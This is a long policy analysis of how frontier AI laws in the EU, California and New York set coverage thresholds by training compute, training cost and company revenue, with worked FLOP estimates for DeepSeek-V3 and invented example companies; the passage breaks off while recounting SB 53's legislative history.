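# Compute, cost and revenue thresholds for frontier AI obligations: where single indicators fail and whether combining them helps

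## What a coverage threshold is for and how it can err

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models put duties on the companies that build them, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Most AI models could never do harm on a large scale, so each of these laws needs a coverage threshold to separate the developers who owe the duties from everyone else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone above a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. American law has many such rules. For instance, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

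AI thresholds have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations are harmless in themselves, and the reasons for regulating by them come from how developers make the models.

### Operations, training and scaling laws

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. A program gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous body of data. Developers call the first and usually largest stage of training pre-training. A foundation model comes out of this stage with broad skills that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers then train it further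 on narrower data, which they call fine-tuning.

Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The laws use the total over a training run, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations, the figure in several American rules.

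The link between this count and what a model can do comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have measured across many training runs. When developers add compute, with more parameters and data to match, the model's average prediction error (its loss) falls along a smooth curve. A simple form is

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to real runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the removable error, and the next factor of ten would take 11 percent of what was left. Returns diminish but keep coming, and developers have kept paying for them: Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010.

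The constants apply to one model design and one training method, so a better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations. The curve is also smooth, with no natural cutoff at 10^26 operations rather than 9 × 10^25, so a legislature that wants a numerical threshold has to choose one itself.

People worry about what a model can do rather than its loss, and capability follows loss less smoothly than loss follows compute. According to the same law-journal article, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. They may be right, but for a sum or a cyberattack, what matters is often whether the model fully succeeds.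 Risk depends on capability, but also on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all loose.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is useful as a threshold mostly because developers can know it before training starts and outsiders can check it. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, and will do so anyway because a large run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A law can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. A capability test can't trigger duties at that stage because there is no model to test before training. A company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or design.

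Compute also costs money, so a compute threshold excludes small developers without a special exemption. At a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which Heim and Koessler call optimistic, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. University groups and most startups spend far less than that.

Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same method ends up with a weaker model. Toner and Fist, however, drawing on workshops on defining "frontier AI" in 2023, expect that strict duties at a compute line would push developers towards creative accounting. They point to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into small ones. Both views can be right, because a developer could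 report less compute without training a weaker model. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method of counting exists, but reply that the details hardly matter when compute grows fourfold a year. That is reasonable for tracking industry trends, but less helpful to a company whose own estimate is 0.9 × 10^26, just under a 10^26 threshold.

Their main claim is that compute should serve only as a first filter, never as a final judgment of risk. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the safeguards required would depend on the results. They would allow some precautions to apply as soon as a developer crosses the threshold, provided it could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's approach of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then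 carrying out a full risk assessment. The general rule is that duties triggered by a crude measure should be cheap and reversible, and that regulators should wait for a better measure before imposing expensive ones.

Bommasani and colleagues are less favorable to compute than Heim and Koessler but reach a similar position. They advise against using it alone and say that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easily applied first screen. They still disagree with Heim and Koessler about how fast the measure is becoming outdated. Heim and Koessler expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Bommasani and colleagues, writing a year later, already list three developments that weaken it: better algorithms, models that learn from other models' outputs, and a shift of computing from training to use.

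### The numbers so far

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent conditions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that instead selects models using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

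The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though officials can also designate models below that threshold. A threshold ten times higher would cover far fewer models. By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed 10^25 operations but only a handful had crossed 10^26, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026).

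California's legislature tried adding a cost threshold to a compute threshold in its 2024 bill SB 1047. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer using average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, defended it by saying that the dollar thresholds would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

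The dollar condition was harder to meet than the compute condition. If 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a developer could have used roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before meeting the dollar condition. Falling chip prices would have widened that gap every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, and would have applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them.

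Newsom gave no example of a small but dangerous model, but the worry is fair. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and the 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models suggests that its drafters had considered this too. A legislature can partly address the problem in the same way, by adding a lower threshold for a field it has reason to fear, though it has to know which field. The complaint about use is a weaker argument against a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would handle the risks of AI in hiring or education through rules on hiring and education, which need no compute threshold. California's later law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 compute threshold and replaced training cost with company revenue as the second threshold.

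### What else a law could count

At the time of the veto, Newsom also asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern these models. The resulting California Report sorts possible thresholds into four kinds, according to what the law measures.

| Property | Example | When it becomes known | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Employees, revenue | From company records | A small company can build a powerful model |
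| Cost | Operations, money spent on training | By estimate, before training | Only a loose guide to risk |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of users | After release | Developers of freely downloadable models may not know |

Bommasani and colleagues are most sceptical of generic developer properties, such as size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organization can produce a very influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also small by head count. A size test might miss companies like these and catch a large industrial company that is only trying out AI. Model and impact properties are closest to what a safety law is meant to address, but they become known late. A developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it first learns that they apply when its product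 already has a million users.

They also warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many will conclude that it does not, as experience with an earlier AI law in New York suggests. A threshold that looks precise can fail this way if nobody outside the company can check the number.

### An error depends on the aim

Their default advice is to pick the threshold that matches the purpose of the law. This is hard because laws on advanced AI tend to have several purposes at once. A legislature may want to find models with dangerous capabilities, to spare companies that cannot afford to comply, or to monitor products that much of the public depends on.

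Tarn Labs, an invented company, has 60 employees and $20 million in revenue. It uses investors' money and unusually efficient methods to train a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations. The model is nearly as good as any in the world at breaking into computer systems. About 5,000 businesses pay to use it, half the 10,000 business users that the EU's AI Act lists as one sign of wide reach.

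Whether a compute threshold of 10^26 operations is wrong to exclude Tarn depends on the law's purpose, which more data about Tarn can't settle. If the law is meant to find dangerous capability, it has failed badly. If it is meant to spare small companies, it has worked as intended. If it is meant to cover models with wide reach, the exclusion looks right while Tarn has a modest number of customers, but it would look wrong if Tarn let anyone download the model and other companies built it into products for fifty million people. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring Tarn in, so the law would then succeed on dangerous capability and fail to spare a small company.

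SB 1047 had this conflict within a single definition, which used an operation count to identify capable models and a dollar figure to protect startups. Because a model had to meet both conditions, protecting startups would have taken priority whenever the two aims conflicted.

### A yardstick: near-frontier developers

Comparing thresholds therefore requires a fixed standard that is independent of what the laws measure. Judging a compute threshold by who used the most compute would be circular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, offers a standard based on performance. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best in the world across a wide range of capability benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

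From here on, a near-frontier developer is one whose best model is no more than a year behind the state of the art on such benchmarks. For example, a company is near-frontier if its best model matches the world's leading score from ten months ago. A false inclusion is a developer that a law's test covers even though it is not near-frontier, and a false exclusion is a near-frontier developer that the test leaves out.

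This standard moves, but a number in a statute stays fixed until somebody changes it. Toner and Fist similarly distinguish between "frontier" as the current cutting edge and "frontier" as anything above a fixed level of risk. They prefer the moving definition for regulation because governments most need information about models whose abilities nobody yet understands. They note that the fixed definition comes to include models far behind the state of the art. A developer that passed 10^26 operations once and then fell two years behind would be a false inclusion by the moving standard, even though its old model is no safer than it was.

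The yardstick has defects, several of which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. A single cut-off in time is arbitrary, since a company thirteen months behind hardly differs from one eleven months behind. The width of the band also depends on the pace of progress. A year covers a wide range of ability and many systems when scores rise quickly, but a narrower range and few systems when scores stall, although a stall would also give followers longer to catch up. The choice of benchmarks matters too, since a developer can tune a model to do well on a particular test.

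A larger gap is that general benchmarks miss dangers confined to one field. A model that is superb at designing pathogens and poor at everything else does not make its developer near-frontier, so a law that ignores it commits no false exclusion. Newsom raised this case, and a threshold can score well on the yardstick without addressing his objection. The yardstick also ignores ability to pay. If Tarn's model is eight months behind on general benchmarks, leaving Tarn out counts as a false exclusion, even if the legislature meant to spare companies of that size.

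Brundage and colleagues do not propose their definition as the best wording for a statute. They observe that cruder measures such as compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A developer planning a training run can estimate how many operations it will take, but cannot know how far behind its rivals it will be when the run ends.

False inclusions and false exclusions can do different amounts of harm, depending on the duties at stake. A company wrongly required to publish a safety plan loses some staff time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a demanding audit might lead a small startup not to launch its product. A false exclusion deprives the regulator of test results and incident reports from a developer whose models are among the least understood in the world.

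## Measuring a training run in operations and dollars, and New York's cost test

Developers usually estimate the number of operations in a training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let them choose between two methods. The architecture method uses the model's design and the amount of training data, and the hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran. The two methods can be compared for DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable model from December 2024, because DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its number of parameters, amount of training data and chip-hours.

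### Two estimates of one run

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, each token makes a forward pass through the model, and the prediction error then makes a backward pass. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives the architecture formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

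where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters that work on each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: it contains many separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only 37 billion parameters work on any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

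6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Putting in all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times as much and well above the European threshold of 10^25. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft, defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define P as the total number of parameters and limit the formula to "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A reader who misses the word "dense" would apply the formula to DeepSeek-V3 and wrongly conclude that it exceeds the threshold.

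The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the H800 shares the basic design of Nvidia's H100 but has slower links between chips and weaker 64-bit arithmetic. Neither difference affects the peak speed that matters here, so the H100's figure will do. The Commission's worked examples use 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and assume 50 percent utilisation, which gives

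(2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 operations.

This is 1.4 times the architecture estimate. The assumed utilisation can explain the whole gap, because the two estimates agree if utilisation is 35 percent. Outsiders often have to guess utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives 20 to 60 percent as the typical range for language models. For DeepSeek-V3, that range produces estimates from 1.9 × 10^24 to 5.7 × 10^24 operations.

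The choice of peak speed is also debatable. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the number format the developer trained in. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which its chips can process about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit one. Doubling the peak and assuming 50 percent utilisation raises the estimate to 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just short of the European threshold. With the doubled peak, however, the two methods agree only at 17 percent utilisation, so DeepSeek probably ran its chips at well below half of their 8-bit peak.

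| Method | Assumption | Operations in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Architecture, misapplied | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Even the mistaken figure for DeepSeek-V3 falls below an American threshold of 10^26 operations, but the discrepancy would matter for a developer whose true total is close to the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and then use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for DeepSeek-V3 is 3.9 × 10^24 with the 16-bit peak. A regulator could also treat an unusually large gap between the two figures as a sign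 that the developer had left something out.

The Commission accepts either method alone, as does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety standards. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute also describes a rougher check, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and ignores utilisation. This overstates the total, so the check can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has crossed one.

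The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true number was 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. This margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training starts, but after the run the developer has logs of what its chips did, and a rule could require a more accurate figure.

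### Which operations belong in the total

Neither formula specifies which computing work to count. This mattered little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. For DeepSeek-V3, the stages after pre-training together added less than 5 percent to the chip-hours. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 20 percent of its compute after pre-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

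Much of this later work is reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, then for each token of training text, training takes six operations per parameter and generation takes twenty. Counting only parameter updates would leave out more than three-quarters of the operations.

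AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move in its practice games took 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, some 500 times fewer. They would count the computation used to generate the games, because their rule includes any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material tied to the model's current state. The games meet the second condition because they would have been of little use for training a different model.

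By the same rule, Erben and colleagues would leave out the operations used to generate most synthetic data (training material produced by a model), because a developer can reuse that data for any number of models, much like a dataset it bought. The Commission does count these operations unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The Commission had less freedom than Erben and colleagues because an explanatory paragraph in the AI Act expressly lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

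A developer may also train a new model to imitate a stronger one, known as the teacher. The Commission excludes the operations used to train the teacher and those used to train reward models, which score the attempts in reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues support a similar position on the practical ground that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to the new model's capability.

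The Forum would leave out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer trains partway and abandons, and so would Erben and colleagues. The Commission exempts work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, which covers most failed experiments. Under these exemptions, a developer could train ten versions, release the best and report a tenth of the operations, even though choosing among ten gave it a better model. The Commission's own reasoning about synthetic data supports counting all ten, because a developer needs the nine losing versions to find the best one, just as it needs the 90 rejected samples when it selects synthetic data.

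Counting every abandoned experiment would be a poor remedy because one experiment may inform several later models, and somebody would have to decide which models' totals should include it. A narrower rule could count full-scale versions that were candidates for release and exempt small tests of methods.

The widest disagreement is over combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's guidelines add up the compute behind all the weights that go into the new model, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25, arguing that joining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide operations this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence that anyone did.

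To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, an increase of a third. The Forum and the Commission both exclude this recomputation because it doesn't make the model any better. A developer that estimates compute from chip logs has to subtract it.

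An invented run shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

| Part of the work | Operations | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Count everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including all attempts | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
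| Training the teacher model | 5.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded branches | 3.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8.5 × 10^25** | **1.05 × 10^26** | **1.85 × 10^26** |

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same model leaves this developer exempt under one rule and covered under another. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data, so Forum members could arrive at either of the two lower totals.

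A training stage can also matter a great deal but add little to the count. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Its preference tuning, which teaches a model to favor answers that a judge rated as useful, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, against 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training, and raised the average score on AllenAI's tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip itemizing stages that together make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless a regulator asks about a particular one. That saves a lot of paperwork for a developer far from the threshold. But if a developer has counted 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the omitted stages could take its total over 10^26, so it should have to itemize them.

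### New York's price for a training run

Multiplying the hardware method's chip-hours by an hourly rent gives a training run's cost in dollars. New York used this kind of cost measure in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a costly enough model distilled from one. The duties fell on each "large developer", meaning a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

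The second figure, the total, could make a difference only for developers of distilled models, because anyone who had trained a frontier model by the main definition had already spent more than $100 million on it. The total also left out every model that fell short of the frontier definition. A developer that trained five models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, at $90 million apiece, would have spent $450 million and had no obligations under the law.

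The act defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run", calculated from the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began, and "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". *RTFB*, a commentary written while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, called this as clear and generous as one could hope for. Using market prices prevents a company that owns its chips from reporting only its electricity bill, and gives a company with a large cloud discount the same duties as one that pays the list price. Because the price is fixed at the start of training, a developer can also tell early on whether a run will cross the cost threshold.

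The words "final training run" were added to the bill late. The New York State Senate's first print referred to compute "used in training a model", which a regulator could have read more broadly. The narrower wording excludes most of what a developer spends on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis of new evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu attribute the rest of the spending to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. DeepSeek-AI's report likewise excludes earlier research and experiments from its well-known figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which is based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

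The act did not settle whether reinforcement learning counted as part of the final training run. The question hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training cost about $10,000. But if a developer spent $85 million on pre-training and $21 million on reinforcement learning, whether the law applied to it would depend on the answer.

"Average published market prices" is vague too. Cloud companies rent out many kinds of chip, and the price of an hour depends on the kind of chip and the length of the contract. The act gave no rule for choosing among them or averaging them, and the developer made the first assessment itself. To see how much rides on this, take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second at 40 percent utilisation. It performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so

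10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

At $1.44 an hour, this run costs $100 million, and the compute and cost conditions coincide. Each ten-cent change in the hourly price changes the total by about $7 million, so a developer with a run of this size could determine whether the law covers it by choosing which price list to use.

For comparison, dividing the architecture-based estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training operations by its chip-hours gives a real rate of about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 81 million chip-hours and cost $162 million at $2 per chip-hour.

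| Useful operations per chip per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Cost at $2 an hour | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 × 10^14 (DeepSeek-V3's rate) | 81 million | $162 million | $1.23 |
| 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $139 million | $1.44 |
| 8 × 10^14 | 35 million | $69 million | $2.88 |
| 1.6 × 10^15 | 17 million | $35 million | $5.76 |

In the first two rows, a run crosses the cost line before it reaches 10^26 operations, so only the compute condition matters. In the last two rows, a developer could go well past 10^26 operations and still have no obligations because the run costs too little. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations also falls below the cost line. At their price of $1.80 per chip-hour, it implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, twice what DeepSeek achieved. Whether the dollar condition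 in California's SB 1047 would have exempted anyone therefore also depended on how efficiently developers ran their chips.

Faster chips usually rent for more, and a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price leaves the cost of a run unchanged. The number of operations needed to reach the cost threshold depends on the price per operation. If that price started at the level where the two conditions coincide and fell by 30 percent a year, a run would need 2.9 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million three years later. Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act had no provision for changing either threshold.

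The dollar condition could only remove developers from coverage. Some removals would have been useful, because a company that repeats a three-year-old training run on cheap new chips is probably more than a year behind the state of the art, and covering it would be a false inclusion. But a near-frontier developer with efficient software and a low price per operation would also escape coverage, which would be a false exclusion. The cost of a run doesn't distinguish between these cases. A developer could also come under the law only because it uses its chips inefficiently, since a run at 20 percent utilisation costs twice as much as one at 40 percent for the same number of operations.

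### Why New York dropped the cost test

Hochul raised concerns about the first version in her approval memo and signed it on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it in 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Cooley. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Most of the changes brought the act into line with California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January.

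The amendment removed the cost test and the clause on distilled models. The New York State Senate's text shows that it repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the new article, a model only has to meet the 10^26-operation threshold to count as a frontier model, and the heavier duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California.

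The main gain is that a company can work out its status once for both states. It also no longer has to defend a choice of chip prices, and its accountants already know its revenue. The amended act also makes clear that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the 10^26 operations, so a model that falls short after pre-training can cross the threshold later. In the invented run above, counting them brings the total to 8.5 × 10^25. Adding the synthetic data would push the run over the threshold, but it remains unclear whether that data should count. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and could settle the point by publishing a list like the Commission's.

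Cheap training runs are also no longer exempt. A developer that performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would have had no obligations under the first version, but under the amended one it is a frontier developer and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

New York gave up a test based on the cost of training the model itself. Suppose Tarn Labs, the invented company with $20 million in revenue, raises enough from investors to train its next model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and $2 an hour, the run costs $167 million. The first version would have made Tarn a large developer with the full set of duties, including a written safety protocol. The amended version requires only the basic disclosures and incident reports from Tarn, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier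 developers. If Tarn's model is within a year of the state of the art, its exemption from the heavier duties is a false exclusion that the cost test would have avoided.

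## California's compute and revenue test

The revenue test that New York adopted in 2026 comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Developers have duties under the act if they use more than a set number of computing operations to train a model, and heavier duties if their revenue is also above a threshold.

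### The definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to foundation models, meaning AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein structures would fall outside the act, however many operations its training took. A foundation model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The act includes integer operations because chips can do part of the work in whole-number arithmetic, which a developer might otherwise leave out of the count. Operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications also count.

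A frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition counts computing power that the developer "intends to use", so a company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of the run. If a company plans 8 × 10^25 operations and later decides to continue to 1.2 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, and nobody outside the company could tell when that happened.

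The words "has trained" have no time limit, so a company remains a frontier developer however far its old model falls behind.

A developer's revenue status, by contrast, can change every January. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries.

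### What each group owes

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Added duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it yearly |
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
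| Using a model internally | None | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessments, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make no materially false statement about following the safety plan |
| Whistleblowers | Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

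Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

As in New York, only large frontier developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue a developer of either size and recover attorney's fees.

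### Three companies

Halden Research, a hypothetical laboratory, has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing. It becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a general-purpose model that will take 4 × 10^26 operations. It had no sales last year, and the money it raised by selling shares is capital, not revenue. The act doesn't define "gross revenues", so interest might count, but $3 billion at 4 percent earns only $120 million a year. Halden is therefore not a large frontier developer, unless an investor that controls it has enough revenue of its own.

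Halden must report critical incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It has to publish basic facts about its model only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. If only its own researchers use the model, Halden doesn't have to publish anything or send the state summaries about internal use. State officials could therefore learn only after an accident that one of the most capable models in the world was in California. If Halden is near-frontier, exempting it from the heavier duties is a false exclusion that lack of money can't justify.

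Orrin Industries, another invented company, earns $40 billion a year from shipping and insurance. A subsidiary with 80 employees trains one general-purpose model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations to draft replies for Orrin's claims staff. The model is two years behind the state of the art. The subsidiary is a frontier developer because of its model, and a large one because the test counts the revenue of Orrin, which controls it. It is therefore a false inclusion that must publish a safety plan and summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the subsidiary had stopped at 0.9 × 10^26 operations, it would have had neither duty, whatever Orrin earned.

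The third company, a start-up called Pell, already has a frontier model. Its revenue was $450 million in 2026 and triples every year at a steady rate. In early July 2027, its revenue for the year passes $500 million. Its legal status doesn't change then, because the test for 2027 uses 2026 revenue. Pell becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, when its revenue is running at $2.2 billion a year.

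How late this is depends on how one measures revenue.

| Measure | When Pell passes $500 million |
|---|---|
| Current monthly sales times twelve | Late August 2026 |
| Sales over the last twelve months | Early February 2027 |
| Sales since January 1 | Early July 2027 |
| Preceding calendar year, as in SB 53 | January 1, 2028 |

Between the first date and the last, Pell goes sixteen months without the heavier duties, which is longer than the year that separates a near-frontier developer from one that has fallen behind. The delay does give Pell certainty, since it knows its status for all of 2027 as soon as it closes its books for 2026, and it can spend the second half of 2027 writing a safety plan. It will need that time because SB 53 has no grace period for a company that has just become large. A test of the last twelve months' sales, repeated on the first of each month, would have covered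 Pell from March 2027.

### How revenue entered the bill

SB 53 at first used only a compute threshold. The July 8, 2025 version defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Senator Wiener then agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. Assembly committee staff explained this condition in an analysis for the committee's July 16 hearing.

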